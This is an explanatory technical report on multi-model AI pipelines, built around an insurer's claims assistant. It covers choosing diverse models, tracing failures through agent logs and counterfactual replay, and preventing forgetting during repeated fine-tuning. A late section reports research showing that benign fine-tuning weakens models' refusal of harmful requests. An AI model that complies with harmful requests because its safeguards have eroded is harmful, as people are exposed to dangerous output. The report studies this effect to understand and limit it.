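$L_{\text{both}}$ is the compressed length of the two replies joined together, $L_{\text{short}}$ is that of the reply that compresses to fewer bytes, and $L_{\text{long}}$ is that of the other reply. If each reply compresses to 100 bytes and the two together compress to 130, the distance is 0.3. If they share no patterns, they compress to 200 bytes together and the distance is 1. The researchers then repeat the calculation with the bytes of each reply shuffled and remove the part of the distance that length and character frequencies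 alone would explain.

Tieman and Markou applied this method to 38 models. Pairs with more distance between them shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmark families, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, averaging −0.22. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen for diversity were wrong about a tenth less often than votes by equally capable groups, and right slightly more often. The method needs only the models' replies, so the insurer could use it with closed models. But the tests covered only questions with fixed answers, not agents or reviews of another model's work.

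Choosing and weighting models can also help with images. Koyama and colleagues combined five judges, with weights fitted to human ratings, and measured self-preference fell from 1.08 standard deviations for GPT-4o alone to 0.15. Agreement with human ratings rose slightly on one test set and fell slightly on another. Bugaud had each family of models vote internally before the families voted against one another. This corrected the answers to some questions on which a large family had outvoted the best model, but errors on easier questions roughly cancelled the gain. A small model trained to choose among the candidate answers did better, reaching 66.5% on GQA, compared with 64.0% for the weighted vote and 64.3% for the best single model.

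The claims assistant's checking model reads the same description as the cost model and never receives the photographs, which is a more basic weakness than its choice of supplier. A weaker model that did receive the photographs could catch omissions from the description that the best text-only checker cannot. To find out whether it does, the insurer would also have to send human handlers a random sample of the claims that the checker approves. Otherwise, the handlers review only the claims that the checker refers to them, and the insurer doesn't learn what it missed.

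## Finding which part caused a wrong result

Suppose a claims handler finds that the claims assistant underpaid a customer. The insurer has logged every message between the components, so it can see what each one received and produced, but it still has to work out which step caused the error. Researchers call this task failure attribution.

### Why a complete log is not enough

A failure can become visible long after its cause. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that misread a grade B on a worksheet as an A at step 26 of a reimbursement task. The mistake had no effect until step 75, when the agent applied the full allowance instead of a reduced one. The inflated amount appeared at step 83, so tracing it to its cause means working back through 57 steps.

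A failed run also tends to contain more than one error. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that 81% of 143 annotated agent logs had several marked errors, with an average of four per log. Some errors do harm only in combination. Suppose the damage description lists a dented door, the cost model leaves the door out of its estimate, and the checking model passes the estimate anyway. The payment is wrong only because both models failed. Other errors are harmful on their own. If the photo model had also omitted a cracked headlamp, putting the door back into the estimate would still leave the payment too low.

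### Defining the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause of a failure by a counterfactual: a step is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. When several steps qualify, they choose the earliest:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the run, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one.

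In the example of the dented door, correcting either the estimate or the check would have prevented the wrong payment. Under this definition, the cost model is at fault because it acted earlier. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the checking model. They reason that a mistake isn't decisive as long as a later component has the job of catching it and still can, so the fault lies with the step that misses this chance. Both definitions are reasonable, but if the two models come from different suppliers, the choice of definition determines which supplier is at fault.

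### How well models find the step

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. Three experts spent 84 hours, about 27 minutes per run, deciding which agent and which step had caused each failure, and they marked 15–30% of their decisions as uncertain. Language models given the same logs named the correct agent in at most 53.5% of runs and the correct step in at most 14.2%. Naming the agent is easier partly because a run has far fewer agents than steps.

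Part of the difficulty was that the logs contained what each agent had written but not what it had received. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be attributed reliably from such logs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with the full inputs, the settings and a working copy of each system. A model that could search these logs and was given the right answer to the task named the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and settings, it found the step in only 17%. When it could also rerun the system to test possible causes, it found the step in 33.3%. The insurer's log therefore needs to include each model's inputs as well as its outputs.

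Several groups have since built specialised tools. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, convert each step into a vector and train a small network to pick out the faulty one. StepFinder takes 0.61 seconds per run, compared with 2.92 for the fastest method that uses a language model to read the log. *SAFARI* (2026) gives a model tools to search logs that are too long for any model to read at once. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, run the log through an open model with 27 billion parameters and train a second network on its internal states. The table shows how often, in per cent, different methods named the labelled step in their tests.

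| Failed runs | Origin of labels | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed systems | Experts | 16.4 | 32.0 | 45.4 |
| Who&When, hand-built system | Experts | 5.8 | 19.0 | 33.3 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | Experts | 12.6 | 29.4 | 35.7 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Experts | 5.9 | 15.9 | 27.0 |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Injected errors | 25.7 | 63.6 | 91.4 |

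Accuracy on real failures has improved a great deal since 2025, but even the best method in the table finds the labelled step less than half the time. Comparisons between papers are unreliable. Naagarajan and Streif list published results ranging from 12.5% to 51.6% for the automatically designed systems in Who&When.

Errors are also hard to trace in runs that involve images. Zhao and colleagues collected 270 failures of agents that operate computer screens or act in simulated physical environments. The best of their 15 setups, GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for inspecting the log, scored 39 out of 100 for locating the original error and 36 for classifying it. Its explanations of how the error had spread scored 85 for being supported by the evidence, but only 15 for matching the events that annotators had marked and 3 for matching the links between those events. The two low scores may be too low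 because the matching is strict about exact steps, and the 85 may be too high because GPT-5.6 Sol also helped with the grading. Even so, a convincing explanation of a failure can get the chain of causes wrong.

### Labels from experts and labels from injected errors

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids the need for expert judgement by creating failures on purpose. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there and lets the run continue to failure. This method produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks. *CatchBench* (2026) describes the collection as covering text, images and video, with labels for the responsible agent, the step and the kind of error. It also lists two sets of failures labelled by people, with only 200 and 204 runs. *AgenTracer* (2026) combines injected faults with replay to produce training data for a model that traces failures.

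An injected error has a known position, and the developers know that the run could have succeeded because it did so before they changed it. But real systems make several related mistakes, of the kinds their models tend to produce. A method trained on injected errors might learn to recognise traces of the injection rather than the error itself. This could partly explain ReCast's 91.4%, since for that test it was trained on other runs from the same benchmark. The score is also higher because the runs are shorter, so even a random guess is right 26% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, scored about 2.5 times the random-guess rate on the injected errors in Who&When Pro, compared with 2.0 and 3.3 times on the two parts of Who&When. Its higher score on Who&When Pro therefore doesn't show that injected errors are easier to find.

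Expert labels come from real failures, but they are opinions about what would have happened. Chen and colleagues measured how much their experts agreed before discussing the cases. Agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Labels can also depend on a convention. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures of a customer-service agent, looking for an action after which the goal could no longer be reached. They found one in only 66 cases (11%). In the others, the agent had stopped too early, and the benchmark by convention labels the step where it stopped. On three sets of such runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67–96% of the time. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance. Accuracy in failure attribution is therefore hard to interpret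 without the score of a rule like this for comparison.

Injected errors are useful for training and comparing methods because they are plentiful and their position is certain. But they can't show how well a method will work on the insurer's own failures, so the insurer also needs a sample of real wrong payments that its staff have investigated.

### Counterfactual replay

The counterfactual in the definition can be tested by running it. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describe procedures that fit together as follows.

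1. During normal operation, the system records every request to a model or tool, along with the result.
2. An engineer chooses a suspect step and restarts the system. Until that step, the software returns the recorded results instead of calling the models. It stops if a request differs from the recorded one.
3. At the suspect step, the engineer replaces the original output with a corrected one.
4. From there the models run live. The engineer repeats this $k$ times and counts the successes.
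5. The engineer then does the same with the original output left in place, and subtracts that success rate.

Canale and Soulis call the result causal repair:

$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{s_{\text{corrected}} - s_{\text{original}}}{k}$$

Here $s_{\text{corrected}}$ is the number of successes among the $k$ continuations with the corrected output, and $s_{\text{original}}$ is the number among the $k$ with the original output.

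The subtraction matters because a language model may do better on a second attempt by chance. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the subtraction, an engineer would have credited those successes to the correction being tested.

Luan and colleagues found a similar problem with rerunning the whole task when they studied 536 failures from three agent systems, using the setting that minimises randomness in the model's output. A complete rerun reproduced the failure only 68% of the time, and replay from a recorded beginning raised this to 81%. Methods that reran the whole task repaired at most 6.9% of the failures in three attempts, while a single correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.2%.

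Canale and Soulis used replay to compare 13 models as diagnosers. Each model read the logs of 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop and proposed one replacement action for each run. Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant. When one of the stronger models had to change the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points, so simply naming the last step doesn't work here. Every model failed to repair the same five runs, which suggests that some runs contain several independent mistakes.

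A repair can succeed even if it isn't made where the problem began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund rescues the run. An operator who wants to prevent the next failure should look at step 5, even if the correction at step 40 works more reliably.

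### Dividing responsibility between two errors

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) proposes a version of replay that needs no corrected output. The same model repeats the step from the same input, which is called resampling. If the failure then becomes less likely, the original output contributed to it.

The claims assistant's missing door shows how this works. The figures are invented. When the cost model repeats its step, it leaves out the door 60% of the time. When the checking model receives an estimate without the door, it passes it 30% of the time. The engineer can keep each step as it originally happened or resample it, which gives four combinations:

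| Kept as it happened | Chance of a wrong payment |
|---|---|
| Both the omission and the approval | 100% |
| Only the omission | 30% |
| Only the approval | 60% |
| Neither | 18% |

Adding up the effects of steps tested one at a time gives a misleading total. Resampling only the estimate lowers the chance of a wrong payment by 40 percentage points, and resampling only the check lowers it by 70. These add up to 110 points, but resampling both lowers the chance by only 82.

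The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, solves this. It adds the steps one by one in every possible order and averages how much each step changes the result:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, $\pi$ an order of the steps, and $P_i^{\pi}$ the set of steps that come before step $i$ in that order. $v(S)$ is the chance of failure when the steps in $S$ stay as they happened and the others are resampled. With two steps there are only two orders:

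$$\phi_{\text{cost}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.18) + (1 - 0.60)\big] = 0.26$$

$$\phi_{\text{check}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.60 - 0.18) + (1 - 0.30)\big] = 0.56$$

The two values add up to 0.82, the full effect of resampling both. The checking model gets the larger share because its mistake was more unusual.

Resampling also can't detect a systematic error. If the cost model left out the door every time, resampling would never produce a better estimate, so the cost model's share would be zero and the checking model's 0.70. If the engineer replaces the outputs with corrected ones instead of resampling them, the failure occurs only when both mistakes stay in place, and each model gets a share of 0.5. Shapley values depend on what replaces the original step, so anyone who reports them should say what the replacement was.

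Shah tested the method on an artificial system in which two of three steps had to fail together. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for the third. The exact total was 0.91. This shows that the calculation works when the answer is known, but the test involved no real agent.

An ordinary replay reruns every step after the resampled one, which can make a correct step look like the cause of the error. Suppose the engineer resamples the photo model's description, which was correct about the door. The cost model and the checking model then also run again, and the rate of wrong payments falls from 100% to 18%, as if the photo model had caused the error. Shah proposes looking for the last step at which resampling still makes a clear difference. In this example that step is the check, so the rule finds where the failure became final rather than where it began.

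### What replay costs and what it cannot reproduce

The failed runs that Canale and Soulis used had 66 steps on average. Testing every step with five corrected and five unchanged continuations would take 660 continuations. Each covers about half a run on average, so diagnosing one failure would take as much computation as about 330 complete runs. Exact Shapley values for 66 steps would require running $2^{66}$ combinations, which is impossible, so Shah estimates them from a random sample of orders. The claims assistant has three models and therefore eight combinations, so running each combination 20 times takes only 160 runs. For longer systems, it is sensible to have a model read the log first and then replay only the steps it flags.

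Replay also requires the system's environment to be the same as in the original run. Recorded results can stand in for outside services up to the suspect step. After a correction, however, the system may send new requests, for which there are no recorded answers. If the cost model looked up prices from a parts dealer, for instance, it would get today's prices instead of the original ones. Luan and colleagues limit their guarantee to cases where the engineer can reset, isolate or restore such outside data. Shah excludes real tools with side effects, because a replay must not repeat actions such as issuing a refund. Suppliers also change or withdraw hosted models, after which the original system can no longer be rerun.

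Even inside a simulation, restoring the earlier state is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which a tool sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved identically, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when it failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies with one another would therefore not have revealed the problem. The saved states lacked the current position in the random number sequence, and adding it removed every difference. The final scores were the same in every case, and no language model took part, so it is unclear how often such differences would change a diagnosis.

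In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed 71 failed runs from a simulated set of phone apps. With the original settings, 42 matched the record completely. Resetting the random numbers before each step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in printed text, and only four runs ended with different data. But a match doesn't guarantee that everything is the same. In one case, two reconstructions had identical printed outputs and databases, yet the same short program could then write to an account in only one of them because the login tokens differed. Before relying on a replay, the insurer should run it once unchanged to check that it reproduces the original failure.

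### What the messages leave out

Reading the log takes less work than replaying it, but the messages may not contain the cause, especially when the cause involves an image. A written description records what the model took the image to show, so a reader can't detect a misreading from it. In 145 of the 270 failures they studied, Zhao and colleagues needed the images to establish at least one critical fact. Without the images, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for classifying the error fell by 6.7 points on those 145 failures and hardly changed on the others. The insurer therefore has to keep the photographs along with the log.

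Some errors with images show up in the text. Of the 62 failures that Canale and Soulis used, 33 came from tasks with important information in images. In 17 of these, the agent had never opened an image, which is obvious from its list of actions. Two models that can't process images were good at repairing such failures, because often the agent only had to be made to open the image.

A model's written reasons also may not show what produced its answer. In the experiment by Asadi and colleagues, models described images they had never received, and their logs would have been full of convincing visual evidence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe another experiment, in which researchers placed the same wrong claim, word for word, either in a model's own reasoning or in a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was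 in a message. Someone reading only a model's arguments for accepting the claim could easily miss the effect of its apparent source.

Replay can test a model's stated reason. If the checking model writes that it passed an estimate because of a certain policy clause, the insurer can remove the clause and run the check again several times. If the verdict stays the same, the clause probably did not decide it. This also works with closed models, because the insurer only needs to control the input.

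Some components pass on internal vectors instead of readable messages, as the image encoder added to GLM-5.2 does. This keeps detail that would be lost by putting everything into words, but it leaves a claims handler with nothing to read. Tools for interpreting vectors can also mislead, as the logit lens did with that model.

Vectors can contain information about a failure that the text lacks. Naagarajan and Streif compared two methods of detecting failed customer-service runs, one using the agent's internal states and one using the text. Given a failed and a successful run, the first method identified the failed one 79% of the time and the second 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then searched the internal states for individual features that were active in failing steps but rarely in successful ones. They found almost none because the information was spread across the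 whole vector, which means an engineer can't inspect it like a sentence.

Replay doesn't depend on readable messages, so it is still possible here. An engineer could replace the vectors from one photograph with those from another and see whether the answer changes. That would show whether the fault lies before or after the handover. An engineer couldn't run this test on a closed model.

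## Fine-tuning a multimodal model repeatedly

Once the insurer has traced wrong payments to the photo model, it can train that model on the claims it got wrong. Suppose it does this for hail damage in spring, flooded cars in summer and roofs in autumn. Each round should improve the model on the new kind of claim, but may also make it worse on the older kinds, an effect called forgetting.

### What training changes

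Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, in small steps that reduce its error on the training data. It works out each step from the gradient, which measures how the error responds to a change in each weight. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning with Dynamic Gradient Guidance*, describe forgetting as the result of a missing gradient. For an old task $T_1$ and a new task $T_2$,

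$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta; T_1 \cup T_2) = \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta; T_1) + \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta; T_2)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the error. Training on both tasks together would follow the whole sum. Training on the new task alone follows only the last term, so nothing stops the weights from moving away from the values that the old task needs.

Fine-tuning can change the image encoder, the connecting layer or the language model. *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives parameter counts for these parts of LLaVA-OneVision, which has about 8 billion parameters in total. The encoder has about 400 million and the connecting layer about 20 million. Most of the rest are in two kinds of layer in the language model. Attention layers, with 0.8 billion, carry information between positions in the sequence, for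 instance from an image patch to the word the model is about to generate. Feed-forward layers, with 5.7 billion, process each position separately and influence more directly which word comes next.

Training can also weaken the match between image features and words. *LLaVAFlow* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the vector for an image patch that shows part of a cat. In the original model, the vector came to represent the word "cat" as it passed through the layers, but after fine-tuning it no longer did. This is a single illustrative example, and it relies on the logit lens, the method that pointed to the wrong part of GLM-5.2. To counter this weakening, Yuan and colleagues keep a copy of the original model and train the new one to preserve the relations between the vectors that enter the language model and those that leave it.

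### Five new skills in a row

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks, one after another, without returning to earlier ones. The model had to identify bird species, count objects, answer questions about medical images, read text in photographs and read analogue clocks. The tasks had 107,910 training examples in total. The researchers ran the tasks in three orders and repeated each order, training different parts of the model each time. They also tested the model on eight general benchmarks, which cover diagrams, charts, documents and everyday scenes.

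The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over the three orders. "Learning" is the improvement on a task right after training on it, and "earlier tasks" is the drop in performance on those tasks by the end of training. Before training, the model averaged 43.9% on the five tasks and 76.4% on the general benchmarks.

| Part trained | Learning | Earlier tasks | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
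| Whole model | +29.9 | −25.9 | −27.4 |
| Image encoder | +9.6 | −12.7 | −10.8 |
| Connecting layer | +2.3 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.5 | −23.3 |
| Its attention layers | +24.9 | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| Its feed-forward layers | +31.1 | −19.5 | −15.7 |
| Part of each feed-forward layer | +30.5 | −4.2 | −2.1 |

The multimodal model lost more general ability than it gained on the new tasks when the encoder was trained, but gained more than it lost when the language model was trained. Mohta, Ak and colleagues (2025), in *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models*, also note that image and language parts often forget at different rates. One likely reason is that the language model has learned to use the old encoder's vectors, so changing the encoder alters the input to every later layer. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the encoder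 is much smaller than the language model and Zhu and colleagues trained it in smaller steps.

The last row of the table comes from the structure of a feed-forward layer:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(x W_{\text{gate}}) \odot (x W_{\text{up}})\big)$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ detect features in the input $x$. The function $\phi$ is fixed, and $\odot$ multiplies the two results entry by entry. $W_{\text{down}}$ then writes the product back into the vector from which the model eventually computes its next word. When the researchers left $W_{\text{down}}$ unchanged and trained only the other two matrices, the model learned almost as much while losing far less of its earlier abilities.

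The pattern was similar in two other models, though less favourable in LLaVA-NeXT. When only the attention layers were trained, LLaVA-NeXT's score on the general benchmarks fell by 7.7 points, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose by 0.6.

### Skills that came back

Some of the lost ability returned without any attempt to restore it. The next table shows scores, in per cent, for one of the three orders when the whole language model was trainable.

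| After training on | General benchmarks | Medical images | Text in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 76.4 | 36.3 | 76.0 |
| Birds | 76.3 | 35.2 | 76.6 |
| Counting | 66.4 | 4.4 | 60.5 |
| Medical images | 74.3 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| Text in photographs | 74.1 | 58.6 | 79.6 |
| Clocks | 66.9 | 56.7 | 71.2 |

After the counting task, the model's score for reading text in photographs fell by 16 points. It then rose by 14 points during training on medical images, so the model can't have lost the ability to read text.

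Zhu and colleagues explain this by a shift in what the model tends to output. The answers in the counting task always contain a number, and the model began to produce numbers everywhere. Asked to describe a picture of knitted boots, it answered that there were two boots. To measure the shift, the researchers had the model write captions for 100 ordinary images and calculated how strongly it leaned towards numbers:

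$$\mathrm{NTB} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{I \in B} \frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{j} \max_{v \in C}\, p(v \mid \hat y_{<j}, I)$$

Here $B$ is the set of images, $\hat y$ is the caption for image $I$, and $C$ is a list of 38 number tokens. The measure takes the probability of the most likely number token at each caption position $j$ and averages these probabilities. The model scored lower on the general benchmarks when this value was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.84. After the medical task, whose answers are more varied, the bias towards numbers fell and the scores rose.

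The researchers predicted from this explanation that leaving $W_{\text{down}}$ unchanged would reduce forgetting, and it did. This is better evidence that the shift caused the loss than a correlation alone. Training only the first 23 of the language model's 28 layers also avoided much of the loss, which fits the explanation because the last layers contributed most to the shift. *Model-Dowser* (Hwang, Nguyen and Kim, 2026) reports that forgetting gets worse when training extends from the last layers to earlier ones. The two results are compatible because the last layers were open to training throughout that comparison.

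The term "catastrophic forgetting" suggests that new training has erased old knowledge, which is misleading for much of the loss in LLaVA-OneVision. The near-zero scores that some researchers report may have a similar cause. Liao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *AWARe*, fully fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about diagrams, and its scores on four earlier benchmarks fell from around 60% to below 1%. Even guessing would get some of those questions right, so the model was probably answering in the wrong form.

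The losses still affect anyone who uses the model before it recovers. Recovery was incomplete, and the clock task undid most of it. Averaged over the three orders, the language model lost 23.3 points of general ability, compared with 9.5 in the order shown here. One of the other orders ended with counting, so no later task could correct the bias. LLaVA-NeXT did worse. When the researchers trained the whole model, its general score fell from 59.8% to 37.2% after counting, climbed to 52.7% and ended at 27.8%. These experiments show that a low score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that knowledge is gone, but it may not always be recoverable. The experiments didn't include the largest commercial models.

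### Replay and penalties

The most direct remedy for the missing gradient is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained the text model Llama-3 8B on a varied sequence of tasks. Accuracy fell by 8 points with ordinary training and by 1.7 points when they stored 5% of the old examples for replay.

Li and colleagues argue that a small store can't represent a whole old dataset, so they add a pull towards the weights $\theta^*$ that the model had before the new task:

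$$\hat g = \frac{\theta - \theta^*}{\lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert}\,\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta; T_{\text{new}}) \rVert$$

Each training step subtracts this term along with the ordinary gradient, and the term pulls the weights back towards $\theta^*$. The scaling keeps the pull as strong as the gradient of the new task, except close to $\theta^*$, where the method uses the plain difference $\theta - \theta^*$. The method applies the pull only at randomly chosen steps, so the model can still learn. On ten kinds of question about images, with 500 stored examples of each, the final average was 65.2%, compared with 66.3% for a model trained on all ten kinds together and between 57% and 64% for four other methods.

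Replay requires old data that an operator may not have. The insurer may have to delete customers' photographs after some years, and it never had the supplier's original training data. The model could generate examples to replace the missing data, but training a model on its own output has risks.

Another family of methods stores no examples and instead penalises changes to important weights. The usual form is

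$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$ for the old tasks and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. A large $\lambda$ makes the model forget little and learn little. SEFE, one of the methods in Li and colleagues' comparison, penalises changes to the most critical entries of the weight update. The difficulty lies in finding out which weights are important, which usually requires old data and, as Mohta and colleagues point out, is often too expensive for billions of weights.

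A related method penalises changes in the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues ran the old model alongside the new one on the new task's examples and penalised differences between their predictions. When the feed-forward layers were trainable, the penalty raised the final general score from 72.8% to 75.9% and lowered the average on the five tasks from 72.0% to 71.0%. It also worked better than replay in their experiments. But the operator must keep a working copy of the old model, and training ran at little more than half the speed.

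### Freezing weights or adding modules

Before training, Liao and colleagues' method, AWARe, identifies which weights must not change. It works on the attention layers and the connecting layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

1. The operator runs about 200 examples of old tasks through the model and records the output $A_{ijk}$ of each neuron $k$ at each position $j$ of each example $i$.
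2. For each example, the method calculates the overall activity of a neuron, $a_{ik} = \sqrt{\sum_j A_{ijk}^2}$.
3. It compares this with the activity of all neurons in the layer and averages over the $B$ examples:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{a_{ik}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k'} a_{ik'}^2}}$$

4. It freezes the weights of the 30% of neurons with the highest scores and trains the others on the new task.

This method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the questions about diagrams from 23.2% to 86.9%, and the model kept 98.4% of its accuracy on the four earlier benchmarks. With LoRA, a common, efficient method that trains a small correction to the original weights, the model reached 63.7% on the diagram questions and kept 73.3% of its earlier accuracy. The share of frozen neurons controls the trade-off. With 90% frozen, the model kept 99.8% of its earlier accuracy but reached only 54.6% on the new task.

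Much of the protection seems to come from a few very active neurons. With the most active 1% frozen, the average score on the earlier benchmarks was 58.4% after training, compared with 61.1% before. With a random 30% frozen, it fell to 49.9%.

AWARe needs examples of what the model should keep. A general exam benchmark worked nearly as well as examples of the old tasks, but an insurer would have to check whether it also protects the ability to describe dented doors. Hwang and colleagues avoid the need for old data. They have the model generate prompts from random tokens, and use these only to measure importance. Their score for the weight that connects neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

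$$S_{ij} = \lVert J_i \rVert \cdot |W_{ij}| \cdot |h_j|$$

Here $h_j$ is the signal from neuron $j$, $W_{ij}$ the weight, and $\lVert J_i \rVert$ the sensitivity of the model's output to neuron $i$. A weight scores highly if it is large, receives a strong signal and affects the output.

Mohta and colleagues avoid overwriting weights altogether by training a separate module for each task. Module $i$ consists of two small matrices, $A_i$ and $B_i$, whose product is a correction to the unchanged weights $W_0$. After training a module, they train a routing vector $v_i$ that learns to recognise inputs from its task. When the model is in use, the router picks the module whose vector best matches the current token's vector $u$:

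$$h = W_0 u + B_j A_j u, \qquad j = \arg\max_m v_m^{\top} u$$

Ordinary fine-tuning on four tasks in a row lowered InternVL2-8B's accuracy at recognising hateful memes from 65.4% to 52.1%. With separate modules, it rose to 76.8%, close to the 78.3% of a model trained on all four tasks together. Accuracy on questions about documents fell from 89.7% to 74.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 89.3% with separate modules.

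Liao et al. and Mohta et al. both tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same sequence of five subjects, so their results can be roughly compared. The table gives scores in per cent after the last subject.

| Method | Remote sensing | Medicine | Driving | Science | Finance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.3 | 28.3 | 15.6 | 35.6 | 62.6 | 34.9 |
| LoRA, one subject after another | 69.7 | 41.6 | 25.4 | 40.9 | 87.5 | 53.0 |
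| Penalty (SEFE) | 77.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 40.9 | 86.8 | 58.5 |
| Freezing (AWARe) | 79.0 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 91.5 | 62.1 |
| Modules with a router | 81.0 | 66.6 | 53.4 | 56.4 | 91.1 | 69.7 |

Separate modules did best, probably partly because the subjects were easy to tell apart. Car and house claims might be as easy to tell apart, but hail dents and parking dents are harder. The number of modules also grows with every task. The router always picks a module, even when an input resembles none of the tasks, though this hardly affected results on the general benchmarks in Mohta and colleagues' test.

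Freezing, penalties and modules all require control over the training process. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its supplier's service can choose the examples but usually not which weights to train. The insurer can still replay its own claims and test the model on old kinds of claim after every round. Even a round that improves the photo model on every test can make the cost model less accurate, because the cost model depends on how the photo model words its descriptions.

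### Calibration can fail before accuracy

None of the scores so far measure whether the model's confidence is still reliable. Shihab and colleagues tested this in five text models with up to 8 billion parameters, using sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks. They used conformal prediction to turn each model's probabilities into sets of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. By the end of the sequences, coverage (the share of sets that contained the right answer) had fallen by 20.6 points on average and accuracy by 5.4. In one sequence, coverage for Llama-3 8B dropped from 92% to 61% while accuracy stayed within three points of its original level.

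Suppose the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. Before fine-tuning, the model gives 70% to a wrong answer and 25% to the right one, so the right answer is in the set. Afterwards, it gives 90% to the same wrong answer and 8% to the right one, which drops out of the set. Accuracy hasn't changed, because the model's first choice was wrong both times. In one of the models, such probability shifts explained 89% of the variation in coverage loss, compared with 18% for changes in accuracy.

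The paper's most dramatic case is weaker evidence than it seems. After the model was trained on an unrelated task, its coverage on one set of sentence pairs fell from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy changed by only two points. But the model had answered only 30% of those three-way questions correctly before the training, no better than guessing, so its accuracy could hardly fall.

Shihab and colleagues tried ten methods against forgetting on Llama-3 8B, but coverage still fell by 22 to 30 points. Replay limited the accuracy loss to 1.7 points but left a coverage loss of 22.8. Recalculating a separate threshold for each task, with 200 held-out examples per task, worked much better and cut the coverage loss from 33.1 points to 1.8. A single threshold for all tasks left a loss of 5.6 points, and a separate temperature for each task left 11.4. The experiment used text models, so the losses in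 a multimodal model could be larger or smaller.

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight text models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, although nothing in the training data encouraged this.

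The researchers tested whether these models had lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifier still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 models. Just before the answer began, the gap between them had shrunk, most of all in the models that refused least. As with the counting task, the models' states still contained the information, but the output had changed. However, the classifier doesn't show whether the models use that information. Cao and colleagues also cite work on audio language models that still detected harmful content but had stopped refusing.

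*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this loss of safety as a form of forgetting. In its tests, methods against forgetting reduced the loss, and a replay method called DER gave the best balance between safety and usefulness. However, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that too many safety examples made models reject harmless questions.

### Adding abstention without losing right answers

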